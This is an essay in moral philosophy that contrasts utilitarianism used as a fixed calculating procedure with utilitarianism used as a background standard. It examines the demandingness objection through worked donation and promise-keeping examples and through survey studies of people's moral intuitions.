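# Utilitarianism as a Fixed Decision Procedure and as a Theoretical Framework: The Distinction and the Problem of Demandingness

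## Utilitarianism and the two ways of using it

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories for judging actions, laws and institutions by how well people's lives go as a result. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave it its classical form in Britain between the 1780s and the 1870s, and economists and policymakers have drawn on it ever since. Its main instruction is to bring about the greatest total well-being you can, but how a person should use that instruction is less obvious. She could treat it as a method, working out before each decision which option does the most good and then choosing it. She could also treat it as a background standard for what counts as better or worse, and rely on habits, promises and ordinary moral rules to make her day-to-day decisions. The difference matters because utilitarianism has a reputation for being too demanding, and its defenders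 often answer that critics have mistaken the standard for the method.

### The four parts of the theory

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* uses a small example to illustrate most of the theory. A host is buying ice cream for a party of ten and can get only one flavour, chocolate or vanilla. Seven people like chocolate and three, including the host, like vanilla. Each gets the same pleasure from the flavour they like. A utilitarian host buys chocolate, and that choice depends on four separate commitments.

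Consequentialism is the claim that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Suppose the host had promised a friend vanilla. A consequentialist counts the friend's disappointment and any damage to the friend's trust, because these are effects of breaking the promise, but gives no further weight to the fact that the host promised.

According to welfarism, consequences matter only if they make somebody's life go better or worse. If the vanilla comes from a dairy with a three-century tradition, that tradition counts only if it benefits someone. Utilitarians disagree about what well-being consists in (pleasure, getting what one wants, or a longer list of goods such as friendship and knowledge), but this makes little difference to how much people must give up for each other.

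Equal weight is the rule that a benefit of a given size counts the same whoever receives it, including the person deciding. The host's pleasure in vanilla counts as one unit, like everyone else's, so chocolate wins by seven to three. If the host counted their own pleasure six times, vanilla would win by eight to seven.

The remaining part is adding up, which means that the value of an outcome is the sum of the benefits and losses in it. This is different from taking a vote. If the three vanilla lovers each cared three times as much as each of the seven others, vanilla would win by nine to seven even though the majority opposed it. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* treats the old slogan about the greatest happiness for the greatest number as misleading.

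Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, count three parts instead of four, since simple addition already gives everyone the same weight. As critics of the theory, they describe each part as a further loss of information. Welfarism reduces ten guests to a list of ten numbers. Adding the numbers into one total removes any record of who got what. Consequentialism then makes that total the only basis for judging the purchase. On their account, individual people matter to the result about as much as individual petrol tanks matter to a nation's petrol consumption. A utilitarian can reply that the host did consider every guest before adding, and counted them all equally. Still, once the total is known, it makes no difference to the theory whether the person who bears the cost is also the person deciding.

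So far the host has only ranked chocolate above vanilla. Concluding that the host *must* buy chocolate requires a further claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eleven distinct claims inside classical utilitarianism, and the one needed here is maximizing consequentialism, which holds that rightness depends on which consequences are best, so a merely decent result is not enough. Buying vanilla is therefore wrong. Without this claim, the theory would imply only that buying vanilla is worse than buying chocolate.

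### What makes a choice right and how to make it

A criterion of rightness is what makes an action right or wrong, whether or not anyone thinks about it when acting. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to decide what to do. The same distinction applies outside morality, for example in saving money.

Total return determines how good an investment is. A saver cannot know in advance which option will return the most. She could try to forecast returns, but forecasting takes time and she may be bad at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the best procedure might be to keep the risk down by buying an index fund, which holds a slice of the whole market. A saver who buys one and forgets about it still cares about total return. It is the reason the fund is a sensible purchase, and she would have a reason to switch if good evidence showed that another method earned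 more at the same risk.

Most utilitarians propose overall well-being as the criterion, not as the procedure. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculation before every moral judgment. Mill thought it a misunderstanding to suppose that people should have the whole of society in mind when they act, and Sidgwick held that people need not consciously aim at the end that supplies the criterion. The criterion can even count against calculating. A nurse who recalculates before each patient whether washing her hands is worth the time will sometimes get it wrong, and the resulting infections will do far more harm than the saved time does good. If well-being is the standard, she should wash her hands without calculating.

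Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this difference to answer critics who objected that the theory is hard to apply, or that it produces paradoxes when people try. Bales held that these arguments fail because they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same pair of terms for a different dispute, about whether an act's actual or foreseeable effects determine its rightness. A person can hold either view in that dispute without calculating effects very often.

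### Programme and framework

Programmatic utilitarianism means using utilitarian calculation as the fixed method for making decisions and treating its result as binding. Framework utilitarianism means using the theory as a background standard of evaluation while deciding by other methods. These labels are descriptive and don't name established schools. Philosophers mostly write about decision procedures and criteria of rightness instead. For instance, *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) uses "indirect utilitarianism" for views that separate the two, in the style of R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. The programmatic use is close to what *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes as the simplest version of consequentialism about acts, which supplies both the criterion and the procedure for everyday moral decisions. This version is not necessarily the most popular, and Bentham, Mill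 and Sidgwick did not hold it.

It helps to have one case to try the uses on. A donor earns $60,000 a year and can send money to people who live on $1,000 a year. A hundred dollars is a six-hundredth of her income and a tenth of a recipient's. Suppose she is about to spend that hundred dollars on dinner. If she is a programmatic utilitarian, she estimates what the dinner would add to her own life and what the money would add to a recipient's, and she sends the money if the recipient would gain more. Then she does the sum again for the next hundred. If she uses utilitarianism as a framework she does something else, but what exactly depends on which framework she has in mind. The word covers at least three:

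- A standard separate from deliberation: the best outcome still determines which gift is right, but the donor decides by habit, affection or rule of thumb.
- A ranking without duties: giving $1,000 is better than giving $100 and worse than giving $10,000, and the theory declares none of these amounts obligatory.
- A test for rules and institutions: utilitarian reasoning selects the tax law, the aid programme or the moral code, and the donor does her part under it.

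These three responses are easy to confuse because each lets the donor make everyday choices without calculating, but they change different parts of the theory. Separating the standard from deliberation changes the decision procedure and keeps the criterion of rightness. Ranking acts without imposing duties drops the maximising claim. Testing rules shifts the calculation from the single gift to the rules. A utilitarian who does this may recommend rules merely as a good way of deciding, or may hold that an act is right because it fits the best rules. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, and that it can be problematic to do this while denying rules any place in the criterion.

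Utilitarianism may suit institutions but never have been suitable for individuals. Sen and Williams note that it has always been discussed both as a theory of personal morality and as a theory of public choice. Some of its defenders would keep only the public role. Quiggin (2026), in *Care ethics for people, consequentialism for governments, deontology for judges*, follows the political philosopher Robert Goodin in arguing that governments should weigh consequences impartially, individuals should live by an ethic of care for the people around them, and judges should apply the law. Quiggin calls it "impossibly demanding" to ask individuals to sacrifice family and friends for a marginally greater benefit to distant strangers, but concedes that the boundaries between personal, political and legal choices are not neat. They are not neat for the donor, who votes and pays taxes as well as making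 personal choices such as buying dinner.

Someone might also use "framework" for the looser habit of applying utilitarianism only where its hard cases don't come up. Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, observes that people do this in practice. To Smith, who learned utilitarian thinking as an economist, taking $1 billion from Elon Musk and dividing it among 10,000 working-class people looks like a good trade. The same reasoning eventually leads to the question of whether insects matter more than people, at which point most readers laugh and stop following it. This seems right as a description of how people behave, but it is useless as a reply to the charge that utilitarianism asks too much. If a donor may drop the standard whenever its answers get awkward, she cannot use it to determine what she owes.

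### Equal weight and equal moral claims

Equal weight is easy to confuse with a weaker view, equal moral claims, which holds that no person's claim to a decent life or to help is inferior to another's. On this view, a recipient does not matter less because she is poor, foreign or far away. But the view does not commit a donor to treating her own dinner as just one more benefit to be added up with everyone else's.

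Strict equal weight does commit her to that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes what follows when strict equal weight is combined with a duty to maximise the good. A person may not accept a pleasure for herself if passing it up would give a slightly larger one to a stranger, or even to an enemy. She may not feed her own children if she could do more good by feeding hungrier strangers. A parent who accepts only that people have equal moral claims can feed her own children first. She can still believe that every child has as good a claim to food as her own, that other parents may favour their children just as she does, and that someone should help the children whose parents can't feed them.

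In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important "from the point of view of the Universe", Sidgwick's phrase. He then asks whether that point of view should dominate practical reasoning, given that each of us has our own life to live. Someone can accept what Nagel grants and still answer no, which is roughly the position of a person who believes in equal moral claims but rejects equal weight.

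Neither idea means treating everyone the same. A court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would give them all equal treatment but would not, in Ronald Dworkin's distinction, treat them as equals. Equal weight in particular can produce very unequal shares, because the money goes wherever it does the most good. Some philosophers also think that respect for people's equal standing is a reason against adding up benefits and harms across people. John Taurek imagined a choice between saving one person and saving five, and argued for tossing a coin, since always saving the five leaves the one with no chance. His conclusion has been much criticized, but it does at least show that the step from equal standing to the utilitarian sum needs an argument, and that a person can reject that step without thinking anyone inferior.

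### Going beyond duty

An act is supererogatory if it is morally good but not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) dates the modern discussion to 1958, when J. O. Urmson published "Saints and Heroes". Philosophers had usually classed acts as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Urmson pointed out that when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save others, his act fits none of these categories, because it is far better than merely permissible but nobody could have demanded it of him.

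Many people would put a large gift to charity in the same class, as a less dramatic example. A maximising utilitarian has trouble agreeing. If the donor must bring about the best outcome she can, then the best gift is her duty, any smaller gift is wrong, and she can do nothing better than her duty. Mill offered a way to soften this by reserving the word "wrong" for failures that deserve punishment, so a donor who ought to give more might do no wrong by keeping the money.

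Using utilitarianism as a framework rather than a fixed decision procedure saves some effort, since a donor who gives by a standing rule does not have to calculate before every purchase. But people who find utilitarianism too demanding object to the money, time and plans they would have to give up, and following a standing rule can require just as much sacrifice as calculating each time. To answer their objection, a framework has to either reduce the sacrifice that the theory requires or explain why the donor does no wrong when she declines to make it.

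## Utilitarian calculation as a fixed decision procedure

A donor who stops before every purchase to compare her own benefit with a stranger's is following a decision procedure with four features. It covers all her decisions, from choosing a career to buying a sandwich. She makes each decision by calculating. She measures every outcome by well-being alone, so a friend's disappointment and a stranger's malaria go into the same sum. She treats the result as overriding, so no promise, affection or sense that the act is wrong can change what she does.

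### Dropping one feature at a time

A person can give up some of these features and keep others. A hospital manager might calculate when she divides the budget but never at home, which limits the procedure's scope. A minister might order a full estimate of costs and benefits but treat it as one consideration among several, so the result no longer overrides the others.

The single measure of value is harder to give up on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consequentialists who count several basic goods and so have to weigh them against each other. G. E. Moore, for example, valued beauty and knowledge as well as pleasure. Some of these consequentialists think that certain values can't be compared at all. If so, a person may list all the consequences and still have no answer.

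A utilitarian can also avoid some of the calculation. J. J. C. Smart, who defends the theory in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), suggests imagining the whole situation that each option would lead to and asking which one you prefer. This requires you to rank the situations but not to assign them numbers. Smart admits that uncertainty complicates the method. Suppose an act gives Smith a four-in-five chance of enjoying an ice cream and a one-in-five chance of toothache. Smart would have you picture five people just like Smith, four with ice creams and one with toothache, and compare that scene with the scene for the alternative. This works only if you know the odds, and Smart thinks that nobody can put a number on the chance of a new war. He concludes that utilitarianism lacks a secure theoretical basis until someone produces an adequate theory of objective probability, and adds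 that ordinary prudence has the same problem.

### Who has held the full programme

Perhaps nobody has ever defended using utilitarianism as both the standard of right action and the method for making decisions. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, calls this view "single-level utilitarianism" and reports no known defender, past or present. Still, three utilitarians or near-utilitarians came close enough to be worth checking.

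Jeremy Bentham is the obvious candidate, because he wrote out the calculation. His *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists seven dimensions for measuring a pleasure or pain:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty
- propinquity, or how soon it will come
- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that the opposite kind will *not* follow
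- extent, the number of people it affects

To assess an act, Bentham starts with one of the people it most directly affects. He estimates the value of each pleasure and pain the act produces at first, then of each one that comes later, and takes the balance for that person. He repeats this for everyone else concerned and adds up the balances. For the donor's hundred-dollar dinner, he would start with her pleasure in the meal, the friendship it strengthens and perhaps a headache in the morning. He would then do the same for her friend and for the people who would otherwise have received the money.

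Bentham gives no unit for any of this. He points out that buyers of land already consider how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. But he concedes that they never consider the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, since that depends on what each owner does with it.

Bentham does not hold the full programme, because he says people need not calculate before every moral judgment, law or court ruling. But he adds that they may always keep the process in view, and that the closer their actual reasoning comes to it, the more exact that reasoning will be. So he treats the calculus as an ideal that deliberation should approximate, as well as a standard for judging acts afterwards.

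William Godwin, an English political philosopher of the same period, put more weight on the overriding result. In the best-known case in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), you can save only one person from a fire, either Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write his *Télémaque*, a book Godwin expected to do great good, or a chambermaid, who is your mother. Godwin concludes that you must save Fénelon. He also argued that no two actions have ever been equally useful or harmful, and that general laws therefore always lump unlike cases together. Anyone who believes this has a reason to judge each case afresh.

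Even so, Godwin fits the programme imperfectly. The fire case is about which rescue would be right, and a reader can agree with Godwin about that without thinking that anyone should calculate utility during a fire. It is also unclear what he counted as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* places him closer to perfectionism, the view that certain human excellences are good in themselves, because he tied utility so closely to the growth of truth and wisdom. Thomas (2019), in *William Godwin*, quotes a later note in which Godwin lists three errors in the book. He had neglected the principle that morality rests only on pleasure and pain, overlooked that feeling and not judgement causes people to act, and condemned private affections without qualification. The first correction brings him closer to classical utilitarianism, but the other two take him further from the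 programme, because a method that works by judgement alone has little influence on people who are moved by feeling.

Smart is the closest of the three. He defends act-utilitarianism, on which an act's own consequences make it right or wrong, and he presents it as a way of deciding what to do. A person who acts from habit or on impulse isn't deciding anything, he argues, so no method applies. When she deliberates, she should choose the act that maximises probable benefit and treat rules such as keeping promises as rules of thumb. Where the result conflicts with ordinary morality, Smart is willing to say "So much the worse for common sense ethics!" His version keeps the overriding result and most of the calculation, but it applies only to decisions that a person actually thinks about. It also casts some doubt on the textbook's claim, because Smart rejects constant calculation as firmly as the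 textbook does but still treats the utilitarian principle as the method of deliberation as well as a test of what was right.

### The utilitarian case against constant calculation

The main argument against the full programme comes from utilitarians themselves and extends the case of the nurse washing her hands to decisions in general. If constant calculation makes people's lives go worse, the programme fails by the utilitarian standard, but this does not refute the standard itself. In Derek Parfit's terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, a criterion can be self-effacing without being self-refuting.

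Chappell (2022) quotes six reasons from J. L. Mackie for expecting calculation to do badly in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*. People lack the time and energy to calculate, they lack the information, their own interests and attachments distort their judgement, and weakness of will can stop them from acting on a correct answer. Other people will treat a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones. Finally, a working morality with hopelessly high standards leads to worse behaviour than one people can live up to.

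The shortage of time is clearest in an emergency. In Smart's example, a man on a riverbank sees someone drowning and jumps in, because he knows that saving a drowning man is almost always right. He doesn't stop to consider whether the swimmer is a dangerous criminal, or whether timid onlookers will have heart attacks at the sight of another person in the water. The choice of a breakfast cereal, by contrast, matters so little that the time spent thinking about it would outweigh any gain. Smart also describes a man who sees that his wife is tired and offers, out of affection, to wash the dishes. If he stopped to compare consequences first, he would make married life miserable. A utilitarian can know this in advance and encourage that kind of feeling in himself.

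Bias is a more serious problem than lost time, because the person calculating may not notice it. Smart imagines someone who has informally promised to take the worse paid of two jobs. If he calculates the consequences of breaking his promise, he will probably underestimate the loss of trust and overestimate the good he could do with the higher salary. He may come closer to what an unbiased utilitarian would choose if he follows the ordinary rule of keeping promises. Moore went further, arguing on utilitarian grounds that nobody should ever think as an act-utilitarian in a concrete case. Smart replies that this exaggerates both how useful rules are and how biased people are. His reply seems right, since a person who can spot a likely bias in the job case can also spot cases where she has nothing to gain.

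People who constantly calculate utility are also hard to live with. If your friends know that you will break a promise whenever you calculate that breaking it is better, they will rely on you less and take precautions against you. Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola, whom Chappell quotes on this point, say that those precautions are bad for society and that a bad reputation leaves utilitarians less able to do good.

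Utilitarians who calculate separately can cause harm even when all of them are honest and unbiased. In Eric Schwitzgebel's *Utilitarianism and Risk Amplification* (2023), a thousand utilitarians each have a button. If any of them presses, ten people will die and an uncertain number will be saved. Ninety-nine per cent of the utilitarians reasonably estimate that fewer than ten will be saved, and don't press. The other one per cent, also reasonably, estimate that more than ten will be saved, and press. The majority turns out to be right, so the result is a net loss. The risk increases with the size of the group. If each person has an independent one per cent chance of overestimating the benefit, someone in a group of ten will press about one time in ten, but in a group of a thousand the chance that nobody presses is only about one in 23,000. A rule against pressing without wide agreement would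 prevent most of these losses.

Smart takes a related case from R. B. Brandt. The wartime government in England asks people to heat their homes to no more than 50°F. A utilitarian Frenchman living there reasons that almost everyone will comply, so heating his own home to 70°F will do no harm and will make him more comfortable. Smart accepts this, provided he can keep it secret. But in a society made up entirely of act-utilitarians, the Frenchman can't settle what to do until he knows what his neighbours will do, and they are waiting to know the same about him. Smart's solution is for each person to disobey with a small probability *p*, for instance by throwing dice and turning up the heating only after a long run of sixes. Let *a* be the benefit to each person who disobeys, *f(n)* the national damage when *n* of the *m* residents disobey, and *P(n)* the probability that exactly *n* do. The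 expected benefit to the community is then

V = P(1)[a − f(1)] + P(2)[2a − f(2)] + … + P(m)[ma − f(m)]

and the best *p* is the one that makes V largest. Smart expects it to be so close to zero that a sensible act-utilitarian would skip the calculation and obey.

### A thousand promises

Someone with good judgment can do worse than someone who follows a simple rule. Suppose a woman makes 1,000 promises over her life. Breaking the promise would be best in 20 cases, and keeping it would be best in the other 980. She judges each case on its merits and is right 95% of the time in both kinds of case. Compared with keeping the promise, breaking it gains 10 units of well-being when breaking it is best and loses 10 when keeping it is best.

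| | Breaking is best (20 cases) | Keeping is best (980 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| She breaks the promise | 19 cases, gaining 190 | 49 cases, losing 490 |
| She keeps the promise | 1 case | 931 cases |

She ends up 300 units below someone who always keeps promises without thinking about it. Her judgement is good, but there are so many ordinary promises that a 5% error rate among them produces more mistakes than there are real exceptions. Of the 68 promises she breaks, she is right to break 19, or 28%.

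The result depends on the numbers. With the other figures fixed, calculating would do better than always keeping her promises if she were more than 98% accurate, if more than 5% of her promises were real exceptions, or if a correct breach gained about 26 units or more instead of 10. That is why few people object to breaking a lunch appointment to save a life.

Chappell also concludes from such cases that an unreliable calculation doesn't reveal an act's true expected value. Suppose the woman knows her record. When her calculation favours breaking a promise, she should infer that it has only a 28% chance of being correct, so breaking the promise has an expected value of about minus 4.4. Once she takes her record into account, keeping her word has the higher expected value. Chappell regards this as plain act-utilitarianism, since the woman follows the rule only because it gets better results.

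The example is unfair to the calculator because it makes her as likely to go wrong in an obvious case as in a close one, and makes every mistake equally harmful. Real errors are probably most common where the options are nearly equal and a mistake does little harm. On the other hand, the example leaves out self-interest, which would push her towards breaking promises she would rather not keep, and the effect on everyone who sees 68 broken promises and can't tell which 19 were justified. Smart's mixture of habit and occasional thought looks better than either extreme. If ten of the 20 exceptions are obvious and she breaks only those promises, she finishes 100 units ahead of the person who never breaks one.

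### Where calculation beats habit

A rule works well for promises because the same answer is right 98% of the time. Many public decisions have no such default. Suppose a health official can fund only one of two programmes, the first with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and the second with a 50% chance of saving 150. *Types of Utilitarianism* uses these figures to explain expected value. The first programme saves 100 lives on average and the second saves 75. Habit is of little use to the official here, and if she preferred the safer option, she would save 25 fewer lives on average each time she faced the choice.

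Her circumstances also remove most of the objections to calculating. She has months to decide, she may have trial data, her own comfort isn't at stake, and colleagues can check her work. Some critics complain that measurement favours charity over political reform, whose effects are harder to count, but she is choosing between two programmes whose effects can be measured, so she should measure them.

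When the donor chooses between two charities, she is much like the official, and she should compare their results if she can get them. When she decides whether to give at all, she is more like the man with two job offers, because she keeps any money she talks herself out of giving.

### Naive instrumentalism

Critics of utilitarianism often attack the full programme, and defenders often reply that this is the wrong target. One such exchange took place in January 2026 on the blog Crooked Timber, under John Quiggin's post *Utilitarianism: it all went wrong with Sidgwick*. Quiggin argued that the early utilitarians offered a philosophy for public policy and that Sidgwick turned it into an ethic for individuals, with absurd results. A commenter added that act-utilitarianism could easily lead to a "philosopher king fallacy" if people assumed someone could know perfectly what would maximise utility.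 Chappell replied in comment 34 that this problem belongs to "naive instrumentalism", which he does not regard as "any part of utilitarianism properly understood".

In an interview, *Discussing ethical altruism and consequentialism vs. deontology*, Chappell defines naive instrumentalism as the view that agents should do whatever seems superficially likely to achieve their goals, however Machiavellian. On his account, utilitarianism is a view about which outcomes to prefer. It produces shocking advice only when someone combines it with naive instrumentalism, and what we know about human error and bias is reason enough to reject naive instrumentalism. His 2022 post compares the utilitarian to an archer on a windy day, who has to aim away from the target in order to hit it.

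This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't refute the programmatic utilitarian, because she need not be superficial. She could allow for her biases, her record of mistakes and the effect on other people's trust, and still make every decision by one overriding calculation. But she has to estimate her own reliability using the same judgement that is in question. Mistakes in that estimate matter most when she believes the stakes are enormous. One reader of Chappell's post objected that the distinction between naive and prudent utilitarians breaks down for anyone who puts infinite value on preventing human extinction. As in the promise example, a large enough gain outweighs any fixed error rate. Chappell's post offers a partial answer, which is that most people who believe they are the rare exception are mistaken. But that is a warning about evidence, and a person who is sure of her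 evidence may not heed it.

Another reader quoted a critic who accused the utilitarian tradition of never holding systematic post-mortems when its "tool" is implicated in a moral or political debacle. Chappell answered that the critic seemed to be discussing how people might misuse the theory, not what it justifies, which was his own subject. Both are fair subjects. The programmatic utilitarian is close to a caricature of what utilitarian philosophers recommend, but some people do reason as she does, especially when a calculation seems to permit what they already wanted to do.

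The case against constant calculation offers the donor less relief than she might hope, because any mistakes in her calculations probably bias her towards buying the dinner. If she followed a rule that corrected for them, she would give more than she does now.

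## The demandingness objection

A donor who corrects for her own bias will give more than she does now, but how much more? Critics of utilitarianism think the honest answer is so large that it refutes the theory. Their argument is short:

1. Utilitarianism requires people to make sacrifice S.
2. Morality does not require anyone to make sacrifice S.
3. So utilitarianism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a utilitarian has to show either that her theory does not require S or that S is not too much to require, and both replies depend on what S is.

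Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery and went back to Maryland between 13 and 19 times, rescuing between 70 and 300 people. Sobel, in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, suggests that she might have rescued a few more if she had looked for people who were easier to reach, instead of returning to areas where she had family. If every act that falls short of the best is wrong, Tubman acted wrongly, and Sobel calls that complaint outrageous. The case counts against a maximising theory, but it does little to defend the donor, because one can think that Tubman did everything morality could require of her and that someone who spends $60,000 a year on herself has not.

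Critics use cases like this in two ways. In the first, which White (2017) calls the "mismatch" form in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, the critic claims only that the theory's verdict is wrong, just as she might object that the theory wrongly permits some act of cruelty. In the second, more ambitious form, she also claims that the verdict is wrong because a true morality leaves people room to live their own lives. She then needs a way to measure how demanding a theory is and a reason to think that the measure matters.

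### Large demands, repeated demands and intrusion

A single utilitarian demand can be huge. Attila Tanyi's *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* quotes a textbook case in which an envelope on your desk is addressed to a disaster charity, and utilitarianism requires you to put all your money in it.

Demands can also be small but endless. In a companion case, you have a pound that you could spend on chocolate or give to a charity that will use it to help save a child from a painful illness. Giving up the chocolate is a small sacrifice, but the same reasoning applies to your next spare pound, and if you always follow it you end up very poor. Similarly, giving up one hundred-dollar dinner is a trivial loss for the donor, but a weekly dinner at that price adds up to $5,200 a year.

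Moral demands can also restrict how a person lives without making her poor. White imagines a woman with a decent salary who hates her career and has saved enough to try writing novels. She would do more good by staying in the job, working longer hours and giving most of her pay away, but she would mainly lose the chance to decide what her life is about. Samuel Scheffler calls this narrowing of a person's options "confinement" and counts it separately from lost well-being, while Liam Murphy thinks it is mostly a loss of well-being. Bernard Williams's objection that utilitarianism attacks a person's integrity is different, because it concerns how she must regard her own projects and would apply even to a theory that required very little.

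### What the donor would have to give

Suppose, as a simplification, that each person's well-being is the natural logarithm of what she consumes in a year. Doubling someone's consumption then does her the same amount of good whether she starts from $1,000 or $30,000. Suppose also that the donor's $60,000 is what she has after tax, and that each $1,000 she gives goes to a different person who lives on $1,000. Each recipient then gains ln 2, or 0.693. The donor's loss depends on how much she has left.

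| Her consumption before the gift | Cost to her of giving $1,000 | Recipient's gain divided by her cost |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0.017 | 41 |
| $25,000 | 0.041 | 17 |
| $10,000 | 0.105 | 6.6 |
| $3,000 | 0.405 | 1.7 |
| $2,000 | 0.693 | 1 |

If there are enough recipients, she should keep giving until she has $2,000. At that point, if she gave another $1,000, she would lose exactly as much utility as the recipient would gain. She will have made 58 gifts, losing 3.4 units of utility in total, while the recipients will have gained 40.2. The stopping point depends on the size of the gifts. If she gave $100 at a time, she would go down to $1,100.

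She can't keep a $60,000 job while living on $2,000, because she needs rent, clothes, a way to get to work and enough sleep. Suppose she would lose the job if she spent less than $25,000 on herself. If she gave away $58,000 this year and then had nothing more to give, the net gain would be 36.8. If she gives $35,000 instead, the net gain is only 23.4, but she can give the same amount next year, and by the end of the second year she has done more good than if she had given $58,000 once. So the best yearly gift is about $35,000, or 58% of her income. She stops there only to keep the job. When she has $25,000 left, another gift would still help a recipient 17 times as much as it would hurt her, apart from the loss of the job.

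The money might also save lives. GiveWell (2021), which evaluates charities, estimates that its four top programmes save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets) on average. At those prices, $35,000 would save between six and ten lives a year, and the weekly dinners cost about as much as saving one life. GiveWell last updated these estimates in November 2025, rounds them up to the nearest $500, and warns that they are often highly uncertain. They are also averages over past grants, so further donations may achieve less per dollar. In one of GiveWell's hypothetical examples, the best places already have nets and saving a life with additional money costs $8,000. Even at that price, the donor would save four people a year.

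### Ignorance, burnout and other people's reactions

Utilitarians have many arguments that the theory requires less than this. Sobel lists thirteen replies to the objection, several of which concern what would happen if people tried to give so much.

One is that the donor doesn't know enough about distant strangers to help them efficiently, and should look after people she understands. Mill suggested something like this. It may have been good advice when money and information travelled slowly, but Sobel doubts that it fits the present world, and the arithmetic supports that doubt. If the recipient gets only $100 of every $1,000, the gain falls to 0.095, which is still more than five times the donor's loss from her first gift. Giving less than $35,000 would make sense only if she believed that less than $40 of every $1,000 arrived. Her ignorance is a better reason to give less if she suspects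 that aid does harm on average, but then she should look for a different charity before concluding that she may keep the money.

Burnout is a better reason to give less. People who cut themselves off from friends and comforts tend to stop giving, and a donor who stops after three years does less good than one who gives moderately for thirty. Suppose a donor with $60,000 a year needs $40,000 to stay cheerful enough to carry on. She should then give $20,000, which saves roughly four to six people a year at GiveWell's average cost per life saved. To justify keeping all $60,000 on these grounds, she would have to believe that she could not cope on $59,000.

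Her example also affects how much other people give. If living on $25,000 makes giving look so grim that a colleague decides against donating $10,000, she could live on $35,000 instead, and with the colleague's donation the total would be the same. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Demandingness Objection*, allow for both burnout and other people's reactions, and their examples include expensive dinners with people who would not want to make sacrifices themselves. They still conclude that most of us could do more and that utilitarianism remains demanding in practice. They do not expect the demands to disappear even if every affluent person gave generously, because people alive today could still make sacrifices for the long-term future.

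I think they are right to concede this, because accounting for psychology and incentives lowers S from $58,000 to $35,000 or perhaps $20,000, and most people would call any of these an enormous amount to owe.

### What people say when asked

The claim that morality does not require S rests on intuition, and philosophers usually assume that nearly everyone shares it. Bruder and Tanyi (2014) tested this assumption in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*. They gave 143 students and staff at a German university one of four stories, each in four versions. In one story, a newly qualified engineer can build an orphanage in Africa that nobody else will build, or take a job that a friend offers at home. The job's appeal varies between versions, and in the most tempting one it is both very lucrative and the job the engineer has always dreamed of. Participants said what they would do, what was the thing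 to do "overall", and what morality demanded.

As the sacrifice grew, more people rejected it. But even in the most demanding versions, on average fewer than half of people thought the self-interested choice was the thing to do overall. The highest figure for any story was 63%, for keeping a large inheritance that could have gone to fight deadly diseases. Fewer than 28% thought both that the sacrifice was not the thing to do and that morality did not demand it.

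Because answers to hypothetical stories have no real consequences for participants, Bruder and Tanyi also asked 357 people to divide €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme. The participants knew that one person's choice would be carried out. Some had first listed ways to spend the money, and some believed they had earned it by estimating the number of dots in a set of pictures. Those who had listed ways to spend the money and also believed they had earned it thought it reasonable to keep a little under 60% and said they would keep 67.5%. Participants on average said that morality allowed them to keep about 26%.

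In a follow-up, 265 people judged six cases based on the philosophical literature. These are the percentages who rejected the sacrifice:

| Sacrifice | Would not do it | Not the thing to do overall | Morality does not demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all your money to disaster victims | 96 | 79 | 59 |
| Spend thirty years working with destitute people | 94 | 58 | 40 |
| Take an unfulfilling banking job and donate all the earnings | 72 | 64 | 56 |
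| Suffer third-degree burns to save a second child from a fire | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Give up chocolate to help a sick child | 41 | 17 | 10 |
| Give all your free time to a charity | 90 | 62 | 34 |

Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, surveyed 1,001 people who matched the German adult population in age, gender and education. They wrote eight stories and dropped two that hardly anyone found too demanding; dropping them, if anything, helped the objection. Fewer than 55% rejected the most demanding sacrifices overall, and fewer than 29% also denied that morality demanded them. About 45% of people with less schooling rejected the sacrifices, compared with about 40% of those with more.

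Bruder and Tanyi conclude that the intuition is not widespread enough to support the objection, since other research on moral intuitions has often found about 90% agreement. This is a fair challenge to anyone who appeals to what "we" all think, but it is weaker against the donor's version of the objection, because most of the stories involve a single sacrifice and she faces a new one every year. The case closest to hers is giving away all your money, and there a majority denied that morality demands it. The chocolate case is supposed to test repeated demands, but many participants may have been deciding about only one pound. When the story made explicit that you would never have time for yourself again, the share who rejected the sacrifice overall rose from 17% to 62%.

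It is also unclear whether a questionnaire answer records an intuition. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* proposes seven marks of a moral intuition, including that it is spontaneous, stable and not inferred from anything else. If a participant reasons her way to the respectable answer, it lacks at least two of these marks, because it is inferred and not spontaneous.

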